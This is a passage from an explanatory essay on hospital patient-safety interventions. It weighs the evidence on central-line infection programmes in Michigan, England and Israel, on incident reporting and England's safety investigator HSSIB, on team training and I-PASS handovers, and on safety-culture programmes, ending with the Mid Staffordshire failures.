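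The English figures also depended on how hard each unit looked for infections. Outside reviewers who checked records from 17 units agreed with 94% of the units' decisions about which infections a line had caused. But some units took eight times as many blood samples per day of patient care as others, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections. English units could also choose their own method of counting, whereas Michigan used independent infection control staff. The closeness of 1.48 to 1.4 is therefore partly a coincidence of how infections were detected and counted.

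### What the observers saw

During Matching Michigan, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours in 19 English units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff. In one participating unit, staff said the programme had transformed their care. In five others, it had boosted work staff were already doing. In the remaining 11, it changed little beyond making staff collect data.

This classification is based on what staff credited to the programme, and people do not always know what has influenced them. The researchers also visited each unit only briefly and did not audit its practices. One of them, Bion, was the programme's clinical lead, so he was helping to explain the result of his own programme. Still, they saw several differences from Michigan that an infection rate could not have revealed.

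| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Who led it | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| How units joined | Together | In four groups |
| Meetings | Workshops for the whole state every six months | Two training events for each group |
| Contact in between | Regular conference calls | Calls that ended after poor attendance, and thinly attended webinars |
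| The precautions for lines | New to the units as a checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
| Average rate at the start | 7.7 per 1,000 line-days | 3.7 per 1,000 line-days |

Staff in all 19 units, including the two that had not joined the programme, knew the recommended precautions and widely used them. Chlorhexidine was routine and hand washing was consistently good. One consultant found nothing new in the programme except the advice to wear a hat. In another unit, someone had crossed out the title on the programme's file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

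Few units took up the parts that were meant to change culture. Only three of the 17 handed out the safety survey, and only three displayed their infection rate where staff could see it. One unit's safety team met only by email. Eight units understood that somebody should go through the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, but only two consistently did so. The old hierarchy remained intact in some places. A junior doctor described putting in lines with only gloves because the consultant on duty did it that way and would make the day miserable for anyone who objected.

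Infection data did not always lead units to improve, either. Some units with high rates dismissed the numbers as unreliable. Others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to fix, though some of them had not counted infections carefully enough to know.

The transformed unit had tried before to reduce its infections, with little success. Its staff had not thought they had much of a problem until they started counting, and the rate shocked them. A young consultant then built a team of doctors and nurses and had senior nurses supervise each insertion and interrupt if they saw a mistake. The consultants let the nurses watch them too, to show junior doctors that the rule applied to everybody. By the unit's own count, infections fell to zero. This is close to how Keystone is supposed to have worked, and it suggests that the methods could work in England, provided the unit had a problem and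 its senior doctors believed in the remedy.

### Did the programme add nothing?

The English infection rates are consistent with the simplest reading, that Matching Michigan made no difference, but they can't establish it. If units waiting to join were already copying the programme, the comparison understates its effect. A large effect in a few units might also not show in the national average. The researchers did not pick their 17 units at random, but one transformed unit in 17 would correspond to about a dozen of the 196 nationally, too few to change the average much.

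The other possible explanation is that years of national pressure had already led English units to adopt the five practices. Since 2001, English hospitals had been required to report blood infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. From 2006 inspectors had new powers over infection control. The government promoted its own packages of precautions for central lines from 2007, and by 2009 some hospitals could lose income if they could not show that they complied. MRSA blood infections halved from 2008 to the end of Matching Michigan. Earlier adoption of the five practices would explain why English units began with half of Michigan's infection rate and why units outside the programme behaved much like those inside it.

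This argument is also incomplete. England had no national count of line infections before 2009, so nobody can show when they fell or what was happening at the time. The low starting rate might partly reflect how few blood samples some units took. Even so, earlier pressure explains more of what the observers saw than an ineffective programme would, because they found almost all units using the precautions but almost none using the programme's own cultural routines.

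If that is right, the English result is not evidence against institutional fixes. Michigan and England both used institutions to spread existing technical remedies, but Michigan relied mostly on peers and persuasion, and England on rules, inspection and money. Many English staff found the earlier campaigns harsh, and as a result some met the next national initiative with suspicion or exasperation, including in units that could have used its help.

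### Israel's two steps

National pressure had clearer effects in Israel. *Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection* (Ben-David, Vaturi and colleagues, 2023) covers all 29 of the country's general intensive care units from 2011 to 2019. In 2011 the National Center for Infection Control, part of the health ministry, issued guidelines and required hospitals to report their infections confidentially. From 2012 it told managers their hospital's rate twice a year. The national rate fell from 7.4 infections per 1,000 line-days in 2012 to 4.3 in 2013, then stayed between 3.5 and 3.9 for four years.

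Counting infections may by itself reduce them. *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters* suggests that units in a surveillance network have fewer line infections, though it grades this only as expert opinion. In Israel, counting and feedback were evidently not enough to get past the plateau.

The government put more pressure on hospitals from 2016, when it began paying them partly according to their infection rates. In 2017 it set a target, doubled the frequency of feedback and sent experts to visit the units, and from 2018 it published each hospital's rate. Units added more precautions. The two that spread most were practice on simulators, an institutional change, and alcohol caps that keep a line's connectors clean, a technical one. The infection rate dropped to 2.2 in 2018 and 2.0 in 2019.

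Payments and publicity give hospitals a reason to attribute infections to something other than the central line. But the national centre reviewed every report, and changing the recorded cause could not have lowered the rate of all bloodstream infections acquired in the units, which fell by nearly a third between 2017 and 2019.

A secular trend is harder to rule out, because Israel had no comparison group. Bloodstream infections from sources other than lines had been falling steadily by 8.8% a year. When Ben-David and colleagues used a model that allows for trends, the second drop in line infections was 22%, with borderline statistical significance. Their surveys of 21 hospitals are more persuasive. Fourteen units that had been using few precautions increased the average number from 6.0 to 9.9, and their infection rate fell from 4.4 to 1.9. The other seven already used about ten, added none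 on average and saw no significant change in infections. Units with high rates also tend to improve by chance, but the pattern fits what happened in England, where many units had little room to improve.

### Infection rates since then

England set up permanent surveillance in 2016. The UK Health Security Agency's *Surveillance of bloodstream infections in critical care units, England* (2025) reports 1.3 line infections per 1,000 line-days in adult units in the year to March 2025. Conroy, Mazzella and colleagues (2025), in *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, warn against comparing the surveillance figures with the rate of 1.48 at the end of Matching Michigan, because clinicians used to judge whether a line had caused an infection, whereas the new system applies fixed rules to the raw data. Only 46% of adult units reported, the highest share so far.

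The pandemic interrupted this progress. England's rate had stayed between 1.2 and 1.6 for four years, then rose to 2.1 in the year to March 2021 before returning to 1.2 three years later. Part of the rise may come from poor records, since hospitals did not always count the extra beds they opened. To check, Conroy and colleagues looked at units that had reported every year and found that the rate of bloodstream infections from all sources rose by 58%, compared with 75% in the full data, so most of the increase was probably real. They suggest that severe Covid and the drugs used to treat it weakened patients' defences, that doctors used more lines, and that infection control worsened.

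Several studies showing that line infections were preventable prompted a national programme in the United States, according to *Eliminating central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Berenholtz, Lubomski and colleagues, 2014). American hospitals also had a setback during the pandemic. Hospital infections rose significantly in 2020 and 2021 as demand surged and staff and supplies ran short, according to *Hospital-acquired infections declined in 2024, CDC says*, a summary from AONL, an organisation of nursing leaders. Chlorhexidine was presumably as effective at killing bacteria in 2020 as in 2019, but hospitals were treating sicker patients with fewer staff.

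American rates have since come back down. CDC's *Current HAI Progress Report*, which covers infections caught in health care, shows that line infections fell by 9% overall in 2024 and by 10% in intensive care. Forty-six states did better than the 2015 national baseline, and one did worse.

England's rate has stopped falling. UKHSA thinks current precautions contain the infections but are not effective enough to reduce them further, and suggests looking for gaps in staffing, training, hand hygiene and the daily review of lines. Hand washing and removing unneeded lines were on Michigan's list 20 years earlier.

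## Incident reporting in hospitals

Intensive care staff in Michigan and Israel knew which harm they wanted to prevent and could count it. For most other dangers, hospitals depend on staff to file incident reports, which are accounts of events that harmed a patient or could have. In *Incident reporting and patient safety*, Vincent (2007) writes that these reports usually consist of basic clinical details and a brief description of what happened. *To Err Is Human* encouraged hospitals to collect them, and reformers hoped they would improve safety in medicine as similar reports had in aviation.

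### From a report to a safer ward

Filing a report helps patients only if it leads to a change that works. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug meant for somebody else. The nurse has to notice the mistake and report it. Somebody then has to investigate and discover, for example, that the pharmacy sends both patients' drugs in identical bags. The hospital has to change the bags and later check that nurses have stopped mixing them up. If any of these five steps fails, the next patient is no safer. Even if each step succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of mistakes lead to a change that works ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

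Reporting is therefore an institutional fix that prevents harm only by leading to another fix, which can be technical or institutional.

The best measurements of this chain come from the US health department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). Its reviewers identified cases of harm by reading the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. They then asked the hospitals what they had known and done about each event. This let the reviewers count the events that hospitals had missed, which no hospital can do from its own reports.

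### What American hospitals missed

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined harm to patients discharged in October 2008. Every hospital had an incident reporting system, and administrators relied heavily on it, but the systems captured only 14% of harmful events. Administrators said staff had not considered 61% of the events reportable. They said the remaining 25% were events that staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases.

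HHS OIG later repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. They had suffered 299 harm events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. HHS OIG's July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed 49%. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and fewer still led to improvements.

| | Patients from October 2008 | Patients from October 2018 |
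|---|---|---|
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40, through staff reports | 94, by any method |
| Known to have led to an investigation | 28 | 17 |
| Known to have led to a change | 5 | 11 |

About 2% of the earlier events and 4% of the later ones are known to have led to any change. The later figure may be too low, because HHS OIG had enough information to follow only 48 of the 94 captured events. If the other 46 turned out the same way, about 8% of all the later events led to an improvement. The improvements included staff training and closer monitoring for similar events, which rank low in the hierarchy of safety measures. These numbers don't measure whether the changes prevented harm.

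According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects of treatment. They could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness, and reporting 16% was not standard practice. Staff identified only 8% of the missed events as ones their systems should have caught. Hospitals also used different definitions of harm.

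Some of these omissions are reasonable. BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes HHS OIG as counting all harm "regardless of preventability, severity or cause". OIG's reviewers thought better care could have prevented 43% of the harm to the 2018 patients. Filing a report each time a necessary drug causes nausea probably wouldn't help a hospital improve.

But hospitals were no better at capturing serious harm than temporary harm, which suggests they were not leaving out only trivial events. Staff can also be wrong about what is unavoidable. The sudden cardiac arrests under spinal anaesthesia had looked like bad luck until researchers examined 14 of them together. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals gave much the same reasons for not investigating events as for not capturing them. They believed the harm was not preventable,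 was a known risk, or had a cause they already knew and had dealt with. A hospital would need to investigate to find out whether such a belief is true.

### Did staff start reporting more?

Hospitals confirmed capturing 35% of the later harm events, compared with 14% of the earlier ones. The later share could be as high as 51%, because HHS OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16% of the events, perhaps partly because it surveyed them in 2023, about five years after the events.

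The two studies also measured different things. In 2012, HHS OIG counted only reports that staff filed, while in 2025 it counted an event as captured if the hospital had recorded it in any surveillance system. Hospitals had flagged 54% of the 94 captured events through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring, such as automated alerts for sepsis.

Fierce Healthcare describes these as the two most common methods, so staff reports must have flagged no more than 40%. That is at most about 38 of the 266 events, or 14%, the same share as in 2012. The events with unclear answers could raise that share somewhat, but the figures are still not good evidence that staff had begun to report more of the harm they saw. Hospitals probably improved mainly by finding harm in other ways.

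Automated alerts are a technical fix that can partly replace an institutional one, incident reporting by staff. An alert can detect a patient's falling blood pressure without waiting for a busy nurse to fill in a form. But somebody still has to investigate and make changes, and record reviews take a lot of labour.

### Reports that hospitals had to send outside

Hospitals must also report some harm to outside authorities. Medicare requires them to report certain infections to a network run by the CDC, and can cut their payments if they do not. As of October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report other harm, usually the most serious kinds.

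HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* checked whether hospitals followed these rules for the 94 events they had captured. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the events and had reported five. They reported four of the nine events that had to go to the CDC network and one of the eight that had to go to a state (two events had to go to both). The events that hospitals failed to report to states included two that contributed to a patient's death and two that caused permanent harm. In one of the fatal cases, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery.

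Confusion over the rules probably explains some of this. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's doctors found it had begun more than three days after admission. In the surgical case, staff could not say whether anybody had reported it, and HHS OIG counted such answers as no report. The sample is also tiny, with five reports out of 15, so the true national share could plausibly be from about 12% to 62%.

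In the earlier study, hospitals had reported to state systems three of the 35 events that states required them to report. The later study's rate was higher, at one in eight, but this is not evidence of progress, because the later study excluded events the hospitals had never captured and the earlier one counted them.

CDC's national infection rates depend on these reports. If hospitals have always left out about the same share of infections, the published rates are too low but the trend is still right. If that share has grown, some of the apparent improvement isn't real. Nine events are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

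HHS OIG lists none of its 2025 recommendations as implemented. It asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to work towards a common definition and classification of harm, and both agreed. CMS also agreed to have its quality improvement contractors help hospitals find weaknesses in their reporting systems. All three recommendations remain open.

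The fourth recommendation was that hospital inspectors prioritize the existing rule that hospitals track harm and learn from it. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not carried out the recommendation when HHS OIG closed it in November 2025. In 2012, HHS OIG had asked the same two agencies to draw up a list of reportable events, and both had agreed to that as well.

### Filing cabinets without investigators

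Carl Macrae, a psychologist who studies how organisations handle risk, thinks hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), he discusses an image that early reformers liked, in which somebody finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft and airlines everywhere can quickly deal with the same wire in theirs.

This depends on much more than a report. Aviation had been investigating its worst accidents for decades before it set up incident reporting, so it already had people who could follow up a brief and possibly mistaken account and get the problem fixed. Medicine had no comparable history. It built online forms, databases and categories, and in Macrae's view it reproduced only aviation's filing cabinets. (British Airways had 47 of them in 1989, full of old investigations that nobody had time to search for trends.)

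Health services usually ask staff to report anything that harmed a patient or might have, whereas airline investigators worry about getting too many reports. Macrae objects that "report it all" wastes a chance to direct people's attention. A hospital could instead ask about particular warning signs, such as missing equipment or too few staff on a shift, and keep a general category for everything else. Asking for everything also makes unusual reports harder to find. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the National Reporting and Learning System, the database for England and Wales, were falls, a danger that every hospital already knows about.

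Managers often chart the number of reports as a measure of safety. But if reports of an error fall by half, staff may be making the error less often, or they may have got used to it or tired of reporting it, and managers can't tell which from the count. A rise is also hard to interpret. When an airline draws attention to a hazard, reports of it go up because more people are looking for it. This makes the count a less reliable measure of safety, but it gives investigators more information about the hazard.

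Macrae also complains that many hospitals send reports to the boss of the person who filed them. Staff may then leave out anything that would embarrass the boss, and the boss may use the report to punish them. Airlines typically send reports to a separate safety team that answers to the board. *Most doctors have negative experiences of reporting incidents* (Stewart, Harrison and Lawton, 2013) similarly suggests that doctors stay silent because they fear punishment or doubt that reporting will change anything. The American figures lend some support to that doubt.

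Macrae's diagnosis fits those figures, since most reported events led to no changes. But it rests on a comparison between industries. He does not compare harm in hospitals with and without independent safety teams, so the size of the benefit is unknown. He had also advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended an independent investigator for England, so he had a stake in that remedy.

HHS OIG wants a common classification of harm so that hospitals will capture more of it, while Macrae thinks that elaborate classifications and rising numbers of reports are part of the problem. Much of this disagreement goes away if hospitals use different methods to measure harm and to discover new hazards. Measuring harm requires a complete count, and reviewers who read a sample of records will get closer to one than volunteers filing reports. A single report may be enough to discover a new hazard if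 somebody follows it up.

### Finding rare and new hazards

*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a published reply to Macrae, agrees that hospitals should not simply aim for more reports, but it sees more value in the existing reports than Macrae did. The research group behind it had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care in the national database and developed a method for learning from them.

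A national database is especially useful for finding rare hazards, as the insurers' files were for anaesthetists. Suppose a fault injures one patient every 50 years at each hospital. Across 200 hospitals, it would injure four patients a year. If staff reported 14% of these injuries, the database would receive an average of 0.56 reports a year, and the chance of at least one report within five years would be about 94% ($1 - e^{-2.8}$). A reporting rate too low to measure harm may therefore be high enough to reveal the fault, provided that somebody recognises the report among a million others.

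Macrae himself cites an English case as a strong example of learning from an incident. A dialysis machine cleans a patient's blood by running it past a large volume of water, with only a thin membrane between them. Hydrogen peroxide, which is used to disinfect water pipes, can cross the membrane and destroy red blood cells. In 2008 the National Patient Safety Agency warned the health service about this danger. The warning could do a lot of good because the problem was ignorance. The people who treat a hospital's pipes may never have thought about its dialysis unit, but once they know of the danger they can check with the unit before adding anything to the water.

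### England's independent investigator

England has since tried to add the part of aviation's system that Macrae found missing. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began in 2017 as part of an existing health service organisation, according to *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, modelled the branch on the investigators who examine air and rail accidents. In 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which has its own legal status, replaced it.

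HSSIB's investigators can enter premises and demand documents, but they do not assign blame. The law also bars them from disclosing what people tell them, with a few exceptions. This "safe space" is meant to let a surgeon admit to operating while tired without losing their job, so that investigators can ask why the hospital had tired surgeons operating.

In May 2026 Hunt told a parliamentary committee that the results had been mixed (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He thought some early reports were vague but that the safe space now worked well. The big failure, he said, came after the investigations. He said that airlines around the world fit a different engine screw at once if air accident investigators call for it, but that often very little happens when HSSIB makes a recommendation that could save as many lives, because hospitals are busy.

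Part of the difference may be in the fixes themselves. Every engine of a given model uses the same screw, so one investigation can produce a technical fix for all of them. Even with better investigators, a recommendation about how to recognise a disease or hand over a patient has to change the habits of thousands of people, in hospitals that all work slightly differently.

Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, gave the committee a more favourable account. HSSIB had about 50 staff and, by the end of March 2026, had made 37 recommendations, all to national organisations. She said one recommendation, on tears in the body's main artery, was saving 300 lives a year. That would be an excellent result for such a small organisation, but she gave the committee no details of the calculation, and she was defending HSSIB against a plan to abolish it.

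The plan came from a government review of patient safety led by Penny Dash, which reported in July 2025. The review found that investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements, and proposed moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates and inspects health care. The government accepted the proposal and put it in a bill in 2026. It argued that hospitals would take more notice of recommendations from their regulator, and promised to keep the safe space.

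Critics thought the merger would stop people from talking to investigators. Hunt gave the example of a midwife who tells investigators about a breach of the rules. If they work for the regulator, the midwife may fear that the regulator will find out and close the unit, whatever protections the law provides. Benneyworth said staff already told her investigators things they would not tell a regulator.

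Macrae pointed out that HSSIB also investigates the CQC, so the merged organisation would be investigating itself. He said that after the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, the police asked the High Court for information that accident investigators had gathered. The court refused, he said, because releasing it would discourage people from speaking to investigators in future.

Patient Safety Learning reports that the CQC also had doubts, warning that one part of the merged organisation might go to court to obtain confidential material while another part fought to keep it secret.

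The government had identified a real weakness, since HSSIB has no regulatory powers and many recommendations lead to nothing. A regulator is in a better position to press for change, but it can't act on problems that nobody reports to it. The merger might have strengthened the response to recommendations while weakening reporting.

The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). DHSC updated its fact sheet on 22 October to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026), dated 26 October, was written for the bill's committee stage in the House of Lords, so the bill was not yet law.

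## Team training and safety culture programmes

English law protects staff who talk to national safety investigators, but most warnings in a hospital never reach those investigators. A nurse who sees a surgeon about to make a mistake has to speak up at once, to a senior colleague they must keep working with. Hospitals have tried to make this easier by training teams and working on safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that affect how an organisation handles risk.

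People often use "culture" for staff attitudes, staff behaviour and the freedom to report bad news, but any of these can improve without the others. Attitudes are what staff write on a questionnaire, such as that their ward takes safety seriously. Behaviour is what an observer could record, such as whether a doctor going off shift says which patients are sickest. The freedom to report bad news depends on how managers treat the person who brings it. Nurses may rate their team highly and still forget to mention an allergy, and a team may hand over patients well while nobody dares tell the chief executive that the ward is short of nurses.

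### Surgical teams at Veterans Affairs hospitals

The best evidence that team training saves lives comes from US government hospitals for military veterans. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 of these hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet, using data on 182,409 operations from 2006 to 2008.

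The training borrowed from aviation. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together. They learned to challenge each other about risks and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Trainers then coached each hospital by telephone four times over the following year. Teams said the briefings had caught problems, such as a patient taking blood thinners.

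Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the rate went from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others. The study measured patients' outcomes as well as what staff did and, unlike the eight-hospital checklist study, it had a comparison group.

The result is still less certain than it looks. The trained hospitals started with more deaths than the others and ended with about as many, which could happen if some of them had had a bad year before the training. The hospitals also weren't trained in random order. Regional directors ranked the time slots by how ready their hospitals were, and Neily and colleagues accept that the first hospitals to train may have been the most likely to improve.

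Dividing the change in trained hospitals (0.82) by the change in untrained hospitals (0.93) gives a rough estimate of 0.88, meaning deaths fell about 12% further with training. The published confidence intervals imply a range from about 25% further to 4% less, which includes no effect. When Neily and colleagues matched hospitals with similar death rates, size and complexity, the decline was about 50% greater in the trained group, a statistically significant difference. Matching only accounts for differences that researchers have measured, however. The 50% compares the declines in the two groups, but *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a later review, mistakenly reports it as a halving of deaths.

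Each additional quarter of the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. This is consistent with a dose-response effect, but hospitals reached later quarters at later dates, so a general decline in surgical deaths would also produce some of this pattern. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications also fell.

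Other studies of surgical team training do not settle how large the benefit is. The same review describes a programme after which deaths fell from 2.7% to 1.0% within nine months, then rose to 1.5% a year later. It also covers a trial that randomly assigned groups to training. Deaths fell in both arms, with no significant difference between them. The interval for the effect ran from 62% lower to 72% higher, so the trial can't confirm or refute the Veterans Affairs result.

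### A fixed format for handing over patients

Doctors who finish a shift have to tell their replacements about every patient, and they often leave things out. The I-PASS programme gives them a fixed order to follow. The doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points, so either can notice a misunderstanding. The programme also includes workshops and practice sessions, and senior doctors watch handovers and comment on them.

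*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the main test of the handoff programme, in children's units at nine American and Canadian hospitals. Researchers compared 10,740 admissions across the six months before the programme and the same calendar months after it.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | down 23% |
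| Preventable injuries | 4.7 | 3.3 | down 30% |
| Injuries that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | not significant |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 | down 36% |
| Drug errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | not significant |

Nurses searched the records for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each one without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. Handovers took no longer than before, about two and a half minutes per patient.

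The study had no comparison hospitals, but the unpreventable injuries serve as a partial control. If the later patients had been less ill, or the nurses had searched less thoroughly, those injuries should have fallen too, but they barely changed. This does not rule out some other improvement in care during the same months.

Much of the gain came from the two hospitals with the highest error rates at the start. In the other seven combined, errors fell by only 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions. Hospitals with many errors have more to gain from better handovers, but they are also more likely to improve by chance. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, while errors fell significantly at six.

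The same research group then tried I-PASS in a wider range of hospitals with less supervision. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector et al., 2023) covers 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. The trainee doctors who did the handovers reported a 47% fall in harm from bad ones.

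That last figure is much weaker evidence than the 2014 result. It comes from a survey that 59% of the doctors answered. They knew whether the programme had started, and they judged for themselves whether a handover had caused the harm. The study had no control group, and its organisers picked the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, though they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no ties to the company.

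Randomised trials have found less benefit for patients. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and Albirair, 2018) reports a trial that introduced a similar format to intensive care units in random order. Staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but patients did not leave sooner or spend less time on ventilators. *I-PASS handover system* (Shahian, 2021) is an editorial on a stepped trial in six Argentine children's intensive care units, where handovers became more complete but preventable harm did not fall. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), an uncontrolled study, found that most elements of the handover were still better after 18 months, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

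I-PASS therefore reliably changes what doctors do, and probably prevents some injuries in some places. The intensive care trials could have missed a modest benefit because time on a ventilator depends on many things besides handovers. The Argentine trial, however, measured preventable harm directly.

Even when the benefit of a defined behaviour is uncertain, others can check whether staff are doing it. A senior doctor can listen to a handover, notice that nobody said what to do if the patient got worse, and correct it the same evening. If a hospital asks its staff to care more about safety, nobody can tell who has complied. Similarly, most English intensive care units used the precautions for central lines but did not adopt Michigan's culture routines.

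### England's Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation, a British charity, paid for a much broader programme, the Safer Patients Initiative. It aimed to make particular procedures more reliable and to change the organisation and its culture, according to Benning and colleagues (2011) in *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals*. The first phase lasted 18 months and involved four hospitals, one in each country of the United Kingdom. Nurses there got better at monitoring vital signs. But only one of 11 changes in staff survey measures favoured the four hospitals over 18 others, according to *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, and that one could easily be due to chance.

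*Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* compares nine hospitals in the second phase of the programme with nine similar ones outside it. One staff attitude score changed significantly more in one group than in the other, favouring the hospitals outside the programme by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

Behaviour improved in both groups. Use of soap and alcohol rub rose sharply, and two common hospital infections declined at about the same rate in both. Doctors' use of a recommended pneumonia severity score rose from 2% to 42% of patients in the programme hospitals and from 2% to 21% in the others. The difference may have been a real effect, but the reviewers had only 50 to 60 patients in each sample, too few to tell.

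Only the death rate seemed to favour the programme. Among the medical patients whose records the evaluators reviewed, it fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in the programme hospitals and rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in the others (p = 0.043). Yet reviewers judged fewer than 8% of deaths avoidable. Even if the programme had prevented every avoidable death, the rate in its hospitals would have fallen by less than one percentage point, and it fell by about four. The difference must have come mostly from chance or from differences between the patients.

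The evaluators admitted that they might have reached a different conclusion without the comparison hospitals. They suggested that national policies and a growing consensus among doctors were already improving care, as probably happened with central lines. There was also little room for progress on some targets, since over 94% of surgical patients were getting antibiotics and over 98% protection against blood clots before the programme began. The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011) reports no significant added effect, although the foundation had paid for the programme.

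### Ward visits and survey scores

Many hospitals send senior executives to the wards to ask staff what worries them. A visit might encourage a nurse to raise a problem with someone who has the money to fix it. Anita Tucker and Sara Singer tested this in a 2015 study, *The Effectiveness of Management-by-Walking-Around*. They randomly chose hospitals to run an 18-month programme of visits covering 56 work areas. On average, the programme made performance worse in the view of the staff who worked there. Areas did better if they dealt with easy problems first and if a senior manager took responsibility for solving problems. Asking people for their concerns and then doing nothing may be worse than not asking. The study does not show whether patients gained or lost.

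Survey scores, which measure staff attitudes, can rise after safety programmes. *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals*, a review, describes a hospital in Bergen that introduced the surgical checklist and a wider safety programme. The largest gain was in staff ratings of managers' support for safety, which rose from 2.83 in 2009 to 3.15 in 2017. *Improving Patient Safety Culture Perceptions in Resource‐Limited Operating Rooms* reports that after a checklist programme at Sahloul University Hospital in Tunisia, the share of staff who rated safety as at least acceptable rose from 71% to 82%, with no significant change in a control group. Among studies that described how teams used the surgical checklist, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* found clearer benefits for communication and safety culture than for complications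 and deaths.

Hospitals with better culture scores sometimes have better results, but this doesn't show that raising the score will improve the results. A hospital with enough nurses may have both happier staff and safer patients, in which case a culture programme would not address the cause. Good results can also raise culture scores, because staff who see their patients recover are more likely to think well of their hospital. A programme may also raise scores simply by teaching staff which answers managers like.

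Even if a better culture causes better results, a programme still has to improve culture enough to matter. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that each extra point on a five-point survey cuts deaths by 20%. A gain of 0.32 points, like the one in Bergen, would then cut deaths by about 7% ($1 - 0.8^{0.32} \approx 0.07$). That gain took the hospital eight years and was its largest on any part of the survey.

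The choice of survey questions also matters. Neily and colleagues cite a study of American teaching hospitals in which surgical complications were related to how well staff said they communicated, but not to their scores for safety climate or teamwork climate. Few studies have evaluated hospital-wide programmes. *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes* found only six, and four of those were at least partly about hand washing.

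### Warnings at Mid Staffordshire

Team training is based on the assumption that someone will act on a colleague's warning. At Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, staff and relatives gave many warnings between 2005 and 2009, but patients continued to suffer. Some went without food, water or help to reach the toilet. Receptionists with no medical training made the first assessment of people arriving at the emergency department. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis reported in 2013.

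Mid Staffordshire, the NHS trust that ran the hospital, wanted foundation trust status, which gave financially sound hospitals more independence. To balance its books, it set out to save £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 posts, although some wards were already short of nurses. It also had to meet a national target to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours.

Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told the inquiry that senior nurses ordered staff to falsify waiting times so the hospital would appear to meet the target. She filed about 100 incident reports, and colleagues threatened her. Relatives complained, and published figures showed an unusually high death rate, which managers attributed to faulty data. The regulator of foundation trusts approved the hospital's application in February 2008. A month later, a different regulator began investigating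 its death rate.

Donnelly reported her concerns, as a course in speaking up would have taught her to do. The hospital lacked managers who would put her reports ahead of the budget and the target. A culture survey might have revealed the problem, but its results would have gone to the same managers.

The Stafford disaster alone does not show that targets are dangerous in general. Other English hospitals faced the same four-hour rule without failing their patients so badly, and Israel's infection rates fell after its government set a target. But Israel's target was for the infections themselves, and the national centre reviewed every report. Stafford's target was for speed, and the staff whose performance it measured could alter the record.

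### England's speak-up guardians

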